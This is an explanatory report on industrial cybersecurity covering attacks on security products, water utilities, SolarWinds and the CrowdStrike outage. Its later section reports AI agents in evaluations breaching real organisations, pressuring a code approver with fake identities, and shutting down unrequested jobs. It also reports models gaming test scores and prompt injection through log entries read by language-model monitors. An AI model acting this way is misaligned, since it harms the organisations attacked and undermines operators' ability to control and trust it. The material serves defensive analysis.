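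### Flaws in the security products themselves

An intruder can also break in through a security product. Google, which sells information about attackers, tracks zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 for 2025, compared with 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in products for businesses, and 21 of those (23% of all the zero-days) were in security and networking products. At least 14 were in edge devices, such as routers, switches and security appliances.

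Edge devices connect a company's network to the outside, so attackers can often reach them from the internet. These devices usually can't run EDR. The combined firewall and gateway at each of the Polish wind and solar farms was an edge device.

VulnCheck, which sells information about exploited flaws, counts more broadly, including flaws that attackers began to use after a fix was available. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that VulnCheck found 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, 15% more than the year before. Attackers were already using almost 30% of them on or before the day the flaw received its public identifier, up from 24%. A company that installs every fix promptly may still be too late for many of these.

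Edge devices were the most frequent target in 2025, ahead of the content management systems that run websites, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that 191 of 672 products were edge devices. These product counts can't be compared with the 884 flaws, because one product can have several flaws and one flaw can affect several products.

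Content management systems accounted for a third of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, the largest share of any category, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck links much of the growth in its count since 2024 to three firms that began assigning identifiers to flaws in WordPress plugins (website add-ons) on a large scale, so the ranking doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have lost interest in security products. For example, if 100 of 400 exploited flaws were in edge devices, cataloguing another 100 exploited plugin flaws would lower the edge-device share from 25% to 20%, even if attacks on those devices hadn't changed. Totals for recent months are also incomplete, because evidence of exploitation often appears late.

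Neither count measures the number of victims, so a flaw that attackers used once counts as much as one they used widely. CyberScoop reports that four related flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, let attackers into more than 400 organisations in 2025. Among the 50 flaws that attackers used most routinely that year, nine were in Microsoft products and five in products from Ivanti, a much smaller company that makes remote-access gateways and device-management software.

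### How much operators can see

The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveys people who work with industrial control systems every year. The share of respondents using monitoring designed for operational technology (OT) rose from 33% in 2019 to 52% in 2024, according to the institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024).

SANS Institute's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) draws on 330 responses and has commercial sponsors. Respondents' organisations detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours, but recovery often took weeks. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) lists remote access and limited visibility of the physical process among the main sources of risk. Dispel, which sells secure remote access, says in its summary, *SANS State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, that visibility drops sharply at remote sites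 and at Purdue levels 2 and 3, where the SCADA system and the site-wide databases are. It also says that half of all incidents began with unauthorised access from outside.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for new threats. Sites under mandatory security rules had about as many incidents as others but roughly 50% fewer financial losses and safety effects. Regulation may have helped them limit the damage, but regulated sites may also be larger and better funded.

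CISO Community's *OT security matures but visibility lags behind* reports a separate 2026 survey in which the share of operators who said they could see all their OT equipment and its communications rose from 5% to 14% in a year. The share reporting between one and nine intrusions rose from 47% to 71% over the same period. Part of this increase in reported intrusions may be due to better detection rather than more attacks, since operators who install monitors will find intrusions they would previously have missed.

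The same problem affects detection times. Suppose plants suffer 100 intrusions and notice 40 of them, 20 within a day. A survey would show half of incidents detected within 24 hours, but the true figure would be 20%. A survey of 330 people also has a margin of error of about five percentage points even if they are a random sample, and people who volunteer for a security survey probably aren't a random sample.

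Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that asset inventory and visibility was the most common area of investment, chosen by 50% of respondents, and that organisations with comprehensive visibility of their equipment were 3.7 times as likely to be able to follow every stage of an attack. Dragos sponsored the survey and sells OT monitoring, so it has an interest in these results. The correlation is unsurprising, because organisations that spend heavily on one kind of monitoring often spend heavily on another.

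Still, according to all the surveys, most operators lack a complete view of their own OT networks, so an intruder may often not need to disable a monitor.

### Fuel-tank gauges

An automatic tank gauge measures the amount and temperature of the fuel or other liquid in a storage tank and checks for leaks. On 2 June 2026, CISA and seven other US agencies warned that attackers had broken into gauges reachable from the internet and sent commands that altered them. The agencies hadn't attributed the attacks to any group or government.

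The agencies don't specify what the attackers altered, and they don't report a leak. Most of the warning concerns what such attackers could do. With full access to a gauge, they could change the recorded tank volume or the pump settings, hide the fill level from operators, or switch off leak alerts. The agencies advise owners to take the gauges off the public internet, replace default passwords and check the logs for changes to alarm limits and tank labels.

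A gauge is both the sensor and the monitor, so an attacker who controls it can falsify the reading and the alarm together. Staff can still measure the tank with a dipstick and compare the result with deliveries and sales, but this check is much less sensitive. US rules require a gauge used for leak detection to find a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour, or 144 gallons in 30 days. The manual check has a monthly limit of 130 gallons plus 1% of the fuel that passes through the tank, which is 1,130 gallons at a station that sells 100,000 gallons a month. A leak of 144 gallons a month could continue there without exceeding the limit.

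### The July 2026 attacks on water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that Minnesota IT Services, the state's IT agency, calls these systems "impacted" because investigators found malicious activity there. The term doesn't mean that every town lost water. Most cases involved equipment for monitoring and controlling the systems remotely.

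Four cities have described the attack's effects, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. The outage lasted a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Plymouth lost mobile communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and ran them by hand. The attack affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, but both cities kept their services running. By 28 July, the state agency knew of no city still asking residents to change how they used drinking water.

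Braham's mayor said the attackers had come in through two internet ports (numbered entry points for network connections) that many Minnesota systems used. "So anyone who was on those ports got hit," he told The Bond Buyer for its article *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*. If he is right, the attackers chose their victims by how they were connected rather than by size or importance. The state agency confirms only that the methods of access were similar and has withheld the details.

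Other states reported attacks in the same days. Michigan found nine affected water systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reports that CISA later put the number of internet-exposed US water systems attacked in July at more than 100. The attackers typically targeted field controllers connected directly to a mobile modem. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so 100 is about 0.2% of them. The risk was clearly much higher for systems with an exposed controller, but calculating it would require knowing how many such systems there are.

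The best official description of the method is the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert of 30 July that covers at least seven states. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. The SCADA system could no longer find the controllers, and staff couldn't log in to restore the settings, so utilities could no longer monitor or control equipment through them. Some reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

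The FBI and the EPA, the US environmental agency, found that the damage depended on what each controller did. Utilities lost information when a controller only reported measurements, but equipment could stop working if the controller also ran pumps. Utilities that could switch to manual operation were less affected in either case. Some victims had similar network setups that outside contractors had installed, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack on one customer after another.

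The attackers didn't need to deceive anyone, and staff quickly knew that something was wrong. But at least one organisation found that someone had altered its controllers' programs at several sites. These changes are harder to notice than a lost connection, and a utility that only restored the connection would leave them in place.

### Disabled alarms in a related campaign

Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies updated a warning about separate intrusions in which attackers did interfere with alarms. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) covers attacks since at least March on government services, water works and energy companies. The intruders copied the programs of field controllers, changed or deleted parts of them, and manipulated the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled the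 shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to operators.

At one site, the altered program kept the instructions that ran the equipment but added others that overrode the safe operating limits. The plant would have seemed to work normally until something went wrong. The attack was simpler than Stuxnet because stopping an alarm inside the controller didn't require a recording of normal sensor readings. A separate safety system with its own sensors could still have shut the equipment down. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but no accident caused by a disabled alarm.

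They attribute this campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. Nobody has officially attributed the Minnesota attacks, but the authorities are investigating whether Iran was involved, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Tenable suspect CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, because of the timing and the choice of small utilities. Mondaq notes that CyberAv3ngers and a second group have claimed responsibility. These claims are weak evidence, since groups like these want publicity. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* reports that the US homeland security secretary told Congress in written testimony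 that Iran-linked actors had increasingly focused on water and several other sectors. That makes Iranian involvement in Minnesota more plausible but doesn't establish it.

### SolarWinds and the privileges of a monitor

Attackers who breach a supplier can gain a route to many plants. Intruders stole files from Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that makes controllers for wastewater plants, and in August 2026 published what they said were nearly 850,000 of them. The company says the files contained no customer passwords and that the theft was unrelated to the attacks on water systems, according to CNA's *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny*. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne said the leak didn't mean anyone had compromised a water system, but that the information could help attackers later.

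The attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds got much further. The company's Orion product monitored networks, and many customers had given it accounts with extensive rights so that it could query servers and network devices. The attackers inserted malicious code into Orion updates that SolarWinds released from March 2020. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, so customers had good reason to trust them, and nearly 18,000 installed them.

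The attackers kept the Orion monitor working because they wanted its privileges. Their code waited up to two weeks before doing anything and disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. It also checked the computer for other security products, stayed inactive if it found certain ones, and prevented others from starting.

The attackers pursued only a small number of the networks they could enter. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those pursued, less than 1% of the customers who had installed the code. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied responsibility.

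In late 2020, the security company FireEye noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login. The investigation led to Orion, almost nine months after the first malicious update. The monitored networks' usual alarms had not revealed the attack. If the attackers had not targeted FireEye, the operation could have lasted longer, and nobody knows how many similar operations remain undiscovered.

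CISA then ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected Orion products. This removed the attackers' access, but it also removed a monitor when the agencies most needed to know what was happening in their networks. In that situation, an owner who depends on one monitoring product must choose between keeping a compromised monitor and having none.

### Wiretap systems and what a monitor records

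Telephone companies operate a different kind of monitoring system. Since 1994, US law has required them to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. This equipment is attractive to foreign intelligence services because it can reveal private conversations and the names of people under investigation.

In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers, whom researchers call Salt Typhoon, had entered these systems at several US companies. The following month, the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected US telecommunications companies. China denies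 involvement.

A government could use a list of surveillance targets to learn which of its agents the FBI had identified. The damage to investigations remains uncertain because it is unclear from the official statement how much of this information the hackers obtained.

An earlier case in Greece is better documented because it ended in a public investigation. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis described it in 2007 in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. From 2004, intruders at Vodafone Greece secretly activated the wiretap function in the company's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had received the function in a software upgrade but hadn't bought the separate program for managing wiretaps, which would have kept records that might have shown someone was using the function.

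As with Triton, the intruders exposed themselves by mistake. In January 2005, a change they made to the exchange software stopped some text messages from arriving, and Vodafone and the exchange's manufacturer, Ericsson, found the hidden software while looking for the fault. Vodafone removed it within days, which ended the tapping but also warned the intruders and made them harder to trace.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

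On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide, with no attacker involved. The update was one of the small files that CrowdStrike regularly sends to its EDR product, Falcon, to describe new attack methods. It went out at 04:09 UTC, and by the time CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, it had reached about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

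CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the new file used 21 values, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had never relied on the 21st value, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed in testing. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory that it shouldn't have. An ordinary program closes when this happens, but Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error stops the whole computer.

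Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so CrowdStrike couldn't repair them over the network, and staff had to fix them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against computer outages, used a model to estimate the direct losses of the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and other countries.

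A faulty EDR update on a plant's SCADA servers could cause loss of view. It would also be a common-cause failure if the spare server received the same update. If two servers each broke down on one day in 1,000, independently of each other, both would be down on one day in a million. If a faulty update also stopped both once in ten years, they would fail together about 270 times as often.

CrowdStrike has since added checks for this kind of error, begun releasing such files in stages and let customers decide how soon they receive them. In 2025, Microsoft made gradual releases a requirement for security companies in its Windows antivirus programme. It also introduced a recovery function for computers that can't start, which lets them download a repair over the network. This function would have saved much of the manual work in July 2024, provided the affected computers had a working connection.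 Many computers on control networks are deliberately kept off the internet, so their owners would still need a local way to restore them.

Microsoft is also changing Windows so that security products can run outside the kernel, and in June 2025 it announced a test version for selected security companies. A crash in one of these products should then stop only the product, not the computer. But security companies run software in the kernel partly because it is harder for an intruder to switch off there, and they raised this concern when Microsoft met them in September 2024. A computer that keeps running after its EDR crashes also has no EDR until someone restarts the product, and the crash may look exactly like an attack to the owner.

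## AI as intruder, monitor and controller in incidents and tests

The attackers who hit Poland's energy plants in December 2025 apparently used AI only to write part of one wiper. A month later, AI models did most of the technical work in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. Defenders also use AI models to read security logs. In 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that were meant to stay inside a closed environment.

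### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and copied large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part about Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

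The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and present the results in Spanish. Gambit found that the attacker compromised several of the victims by manual methods, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

At the utility, the attacker got into the office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office network and the industrial equipment, and identified it as a valuable target without being told anything about industrial systems. It did this within hours, and Dragos says a person would usually take considerably longer. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated attack to guess the server's password. The attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network.

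A well-chosen password therefore withstood the attack in Monterrey, whereas a default password had let intruders into the smaller Polish heat plant. Dragos, which sells monitoring for control networks, nevertheless concludes that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve and that plants also need such monitoring. It is still right that time matters, because the attacker revised tools within hours that would traditionally have taken days or weeks to develop. A utility that reviews its logs once a week could miss the whole attempt.

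Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that physical attacks have stayed rare because few attackers understand the machinery. An intruder who did understand it destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system by misusing the valves. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, and its developers had never finished the part that would operate the equipment. The article argues that Claude supplied some of the missing knowledge in Monterrey by explaining why the gateway was important.

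The Monterrey case is evidence that AI can recognise an industrial gateway, but not that it can work out which valve position will wreck a compressor, which takes much more knowledge. Dragos says that it hasn't observed AI disrupting industrial equipment on its own, and that current models don't give attackers new methods specific to OT.

### Attack tools disguised as monitors

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens field controllers in the United States. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers looked for poorly protected controllers reachable from the internet, and their scripts could read and change a controller's data and program. The targets included controller models that serve as safety controllers, the kind of equipment the Triton attackers tampered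 with in 2017.

The scripts imitated legitimate monitoring software, which also contacts many controllers and reads their data at regular intervals. A network monitor that looks for unfamiliar kinds of traffic may therefore not flag the scripts. The disguise is weaker when a script changes something, since monitoring software rarely needs to. NSA advises owners to look for changes outside maintenance periods, connections from computers that engineers don't use for programming, and changes without a matching work order. The last check relies on a paper record that the intruder probably can't alter.

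The agencies believe the attackers were exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory describes what such access could cause, including manipulated emergency shutdowns, but reports no physical damage. It also doesn't explain how the agencies recognised the scripts as AI-written. Its claim that AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time needed is plausible after Monterrey, but it includes no supporting measurements.

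Many owners may not know they are at risk, because an outside contractor set up the connection. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, head of the security company Frenos, who expects such reconnaissance to lead to loss of view and loss of control if nobody stops it. Proctor has a commercial interest in this forecast, because Frenos sells tests of industrial networks.

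### Attack plans and simulated attacks

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos also tested ten AI models by giving them information about industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps to a specific goal. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered advanced succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the best US model succeeded in 5.2% of its attempts and the best foreign model in 36.2%.

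If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The gaps may not reflect ability alone, because some models could have refused to help. Frenos didn't name the models, which makes the results hard for others to check.

A plan that looks complete can also fail. If it has ten steps and each works 90% of the time on the real equipment, the whole plan works about 35% of the time, and less often if the equipment is monitored. On the other hand, Frenos used a simple setup, and its technical head thinks better supporting software could have improved the scores.

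The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has AI models attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance kept rising as the models were allowed more computation.

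No model had completed the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulated network and never reached the industrial part, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate range in six of ten.

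Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital that quotes Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Opus 5 later completed the corporate range in eight of ten attempts. The difference between that and the earlier six could easily be luck.

More importantly for monitoring, the ranges have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access to the network. Suppose "Cooling Tower" had a monitor that gave staff a 20% chance of noticing each of the seven steps in time. A model that otherwise succeeds 30% of the time would then succeed unnoticed about 6% of the time. The real figure could be lower, since a model that makes many attempts at each step gives staff more to notice than one that succeeds on its first try. It could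 also be higher if the model learned to avoid or disable the monitor, which can't be tested on a range without one. AISI plans to add active defences.

The May results may understate what models can do now. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Restricting access to the best models gives defenders only limited extra time. In a July comparison, AISI found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in closed models' performance.

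### When a log entry becomes an instruction

A language model that reads security logs for a defender can mistake a sentence in the log for an instruction, a weakness that older monitors don't share. The model receives its owner's instructions and the log as one continuous text and produces the most suitable continuation. Nothing in that process strictly separates the instructions from the data. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness.

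Intruders can write parts of a log. Logs often record the username typed in a failed login, and they list files and devices under names that an intruder may have chosen. A conventional rule that raises an alarm after five failed logins works the same way whatever the usernames are, but a language model also interprets their meaning, so an intruder can enter a message to the model as a username. Such a message is a form of what Paxson called subterfuge, in which the monitor keeps running but is misled. It is unusually easy to attempt because the attacker can use ordinary language and doesn't need to know the monitor's code.

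A predictive model that receives only numbers from a plant doesn't have this weakness. An intruder can still send it a false flow reading, but can't use that reading to instruct it to ignore an alarm. The risk is therefore greatest in the business network, where language models are most common.

How much harm a misled model can do depends on its powers. If the model only adds alarms to those of older monitors, an intruder who misleads it can suppress only the model's alarms. If the model can close other monitors' alarms or change firewall rules, the intruder may be able to use those powers through entries in the log the model reads.

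Industrial plants have little official advice on this problem. CISA and its partner agencies mention prompt injection as an example of a risk specific to AI, but give no separate advice for models that read logs. Several of their general recommendations would help. They advise owners to record everything that goes into and comes out of an AI system, to give the AI its own identity in the logs, and to have the plant send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access to the control network. Investigators could later find the planted sentence in the record of inputs and outputs, provided the model can't edit it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fully prevent prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

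A language model can also miss an intruder when no one is misleading it. Security Today (2026) describes a test by Simbian, a company that sells AI for security teams. Simbian used genuine Windows logs but changed the computers' names and addresses so that models couldn't rely on memorised data. Mid-priced models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, levelled off at a detection rate of about 2%, often because they treated the job as finished and stopped investigating. Simbian concludes that models need additional software to guide the investigation, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Staff who receive a report of "no intruder found" can't tell whether the search was thorough or ended early unless the report also lists what the model examined.

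### Agents that went outside their scope

The clearest evidence that AI agents may act against their operators' instructions comes from AI developers and testers, whose agents worked on computers rather than physical equipment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), in August, alongside a separate investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

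Later that month, during a cyber test at AISI, agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). They also created false online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that AISI's security team became suspicious on 28 July because of unusual data transfers from its research systems. Network monitoring that didn't depend on the agents' own reports had detected their activity.

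Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an earlier, less harmful case in which an early version of Mythos, told to end one evaluation job, also shut down others. A controller that did the same with pumps could cause an outage without trying to hide anything.

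The developers responded partly by stopping work:

- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again after another agent got past a network filter.
- Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- AISI changed the security of its test environment, and said in October that some of the work remained to be done.

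These measures make an agent less likely to escape a test, but they don't necessarily change what it would do if it escaped. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time entirely in simulation.

All these agents were being evaluated, many of them on hacking tasks with some safeguards disabled, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes attempted actions that users hadn't asked for, but at low absolute rates. A low rate can still matter in a plant. An agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes, as the operators at Yokkaichi once did, makes about 35,000 a year. If one decision in 10,000 (an invented figure) went beyond the agent's instructions, the plant would see three or four such decisions a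 year.

Cheating in tests may carry over to plants more directly. In all of its cyber capability evaluations, AISI found models looking for ways to score well without doing the task as intended. If a plant's owner rewards a controller for keeping the number of alarms low, the controller could run the process better, or it could raise the alarm limits if its account allows that. Raising the limits would suppress alarms, and the controller could do it without any hostility towards the operators.

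There appears to be no public case in which an AI system that ran physical equipment suppressed its own monitor. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because few plants let AI act directly. If a controller did hide a problem, staff might also blame the eventual damage on a broken sensor or a worn pump.

### Automatic defence or human approval

If attackers use AI to work faster, defenders may have to respond without waiting for a person. The decoy files at the larger Polish plant triggered an automatic block after the wiper had started on more than 100 machines, and many more would probably have lost data if the block had needed a person's approval. Attackers can also choose a time when few staff are at work, as they did at the smaller plant, arriving at about 5:30 in the morning. Harry Thomas, the technical head of Frenos, told Sabin that AI doesn't lack patience or need sleep,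 which is also true of the AI that defenders use.

CISA and its partner agencies are more cautious in their guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). CISA lists autonomous defence among the functions of business networks, but advises owners to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is involved. One reason is safety. Another is that AI may respond too slowly for some control tasks, which weakens the case for using it wherever a simple relay can act in milliseconds. The agencies also expect people involved in decisions to keep up the skills they would need in an emergency.

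Automatic responses can be as disruptive as an attack. Industrial equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, whoever sends them. Whether an automatic response is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Let f be the number of false responses a year and c the cost of each. Let a be the number of attacks a year in which a person would react too late, s the share of those that the automatic response stops, and L the loss from each. The response pays for itself as long as

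f × c < a × s × L.

Suppose such attacks happen once every ten years and cost $5 million each, and the automatic response stops 80% of them. The right-hand side is then $400,000 a year. The costs in the table are invented.

| Automatic response | Cost of a false response | Break-even number of false responses |
|---|---|---|
| Block one unfamiliar laptop | $500 | 800 a year |
| Disconnect the office network from the control network | $50,000 | 8 a year |
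| Stop the plant | $2 million | 1 in five years |

A detector reliable enough for blocking a laptop could therefore be far too unreliable for shutting down the plant. The calculation also assumes that false responses happen by chance, but an attacker who finds out what triggers a shutdown can cause one deliberately, without access to the equipment.

Human approval has limits too. A person who has to approve a proposal every 15 minutes may soon do so without much thought, and a rogue controller's false readings can mislead a person as easily as they mislead a monitor. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and using those readings to decide when a person should step in. This works only if the process changes slowly enough for someone to check it.

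Plants already let a safety system stop the whole process without an operator's approval, but that system relies on its own sensors. An AI defender would act on logs and network traffic, some of which the intruder may have written.

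## Designs that keep one compromised system from disabling the rest

No plant can rule out an intruder or a rogue controller, but engineers can arrange the equipment so that taking over one part doesn't automatically give control of the rest. The Polish wind and solar farms lacked this separation, because a single firewall gave access to almost everything behind it. Separation takes money and time and makes the plant less convenient to run, and its value depends on how independent the parts really are.

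### What a shared cause does to two layers

Suppose a plant has two protective layers, such as a safety system and an alarm that prompts an operator to act, and each fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If they fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a blockage in a pipe that leads to both pressure sensors. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe the usual way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model. It splits each layer's chance of failure, p, into a shared part and an independent part. If β (beta) is the shared fraction, the chance that both layers fail is about

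βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about once in 925 demands. The table gives the result for other values, assuming that a shared cause disables every layer.

| Shared fraction of failures | Two layers fail together once in | Three layers fail together once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 demands | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 | 9,904 |
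| 5% | 1,694 | 1,997 |
| 10% | 925 | 999 |
| 20% | 484 | 500 |

Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps. If 10% of each layer's failures are shared, going from two layers to three reduces the rate at which all layers fail together from once in 925 to once in 999. Keeping two layers and halving the shared fraction to 5% reduces it to once in 1,694.

Safety equipment may fail from shared causes more often than engineers assume. Hauge's team, led by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested that 11% to 20% of failures have a shared cause, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. For shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5% to 12%. At 12%, two layers that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together about once in 780, more than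 twice as often as at 5%. The installations differed greatly, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

These figures come from faults in design, corrosion, poor maintenance and similar causes. An attacker deliberately looks for a shared cause and can also create the dangerous condition that the layers are meant to control. Suppose such a condition arises by chance once in ten years, and two layers with a 10% shared fraction allow an accident about once in 9,250 years. If someone also steals an account that controls both layers once in 500 years and uses it to cause an accident, the plant has an accident about once in 475 years. Removing the shared account would improve safety far more than buying better valves.

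Regular tests also matter, because a safety system can be out of action for months without anyone noticing. The international standard IEC 61508 includes the time between tests in its formula for joint failures, which the industry group The 61508 Association (2024) reproduces in its training material. Suppose a valve has a 2% chance of failing unnoticed each year and staff test it annually. A failure then goes undetected for six months on average, so the valve has a 1% chance of not working when needed. If two such valves are tested on the same day and 10% of failures affect both, the formula predicts that both will fail about once in every 900 times they are needed. Testing every six months reduces that to about once in 1,900. A test can also reveal that someone has deliberately disabled a valve, provided the result doesn't come through equipment the attacker controls.

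### A monitor the controller can't switch off

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) applies zero trust, an idea from office security, to plants. Under zero trust, users and devices don't get access just because they are on the internal network, and defenders plan as if an intruder were already inside. CISA wrote the guide with four other US departments and agencies, mainly for government plants. Much of its advice would also make monitors harder to suppress.

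Separate accounts are the cheapest step. An intruder who controls the directory server can often log in to every system that relies on it, possibly including the monitor's console. CISA advises plants to give operational technology its own directory, with no trust relationship to the office directory. By the same reasoning, the monitor's administrators should have accounts that don't depend on the directory they monitor. The organization then has to maintain a second set of accounts and remember to close both when an employee leaves.

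A network monitor needs a copy of the control network's traffic but doesn't need to send anything into that network. Many switches can supply the copy, but anyone who can reconfigure the switch can turn the copying off. A network tap, a separate device inserted into the cable, copies the traffic without relying on the switch's settings. The monitor can send its data over a separate network, so an intruder on the control network can't easily reach the monitor.

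Each cable to be monitored needs its own tap, and a tap doesn't help much if the messages are encrypted. CISA considers encryption less important inside most control networks than digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. If messages are signed but not encrypted, a monitor can still check what they command, and an expired certificate is less likely to halt the plant.

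For data that leaves the plant, the strictest option is a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. Typically one end of an optical fibre has a light source and the other has only a light detector. An intruder in the office network can't send a command back through it, even with stolen passwords. But the receiver can't request missing data either, so the sender has to transmit important data more than once. Staff also need another route for updates and repairs, which may become the new weak point. For EDR updates, CISA suggests a server between the office and control networks that downloads each update and passes it on, so that the protected computers don't communicate with the supplier directly.

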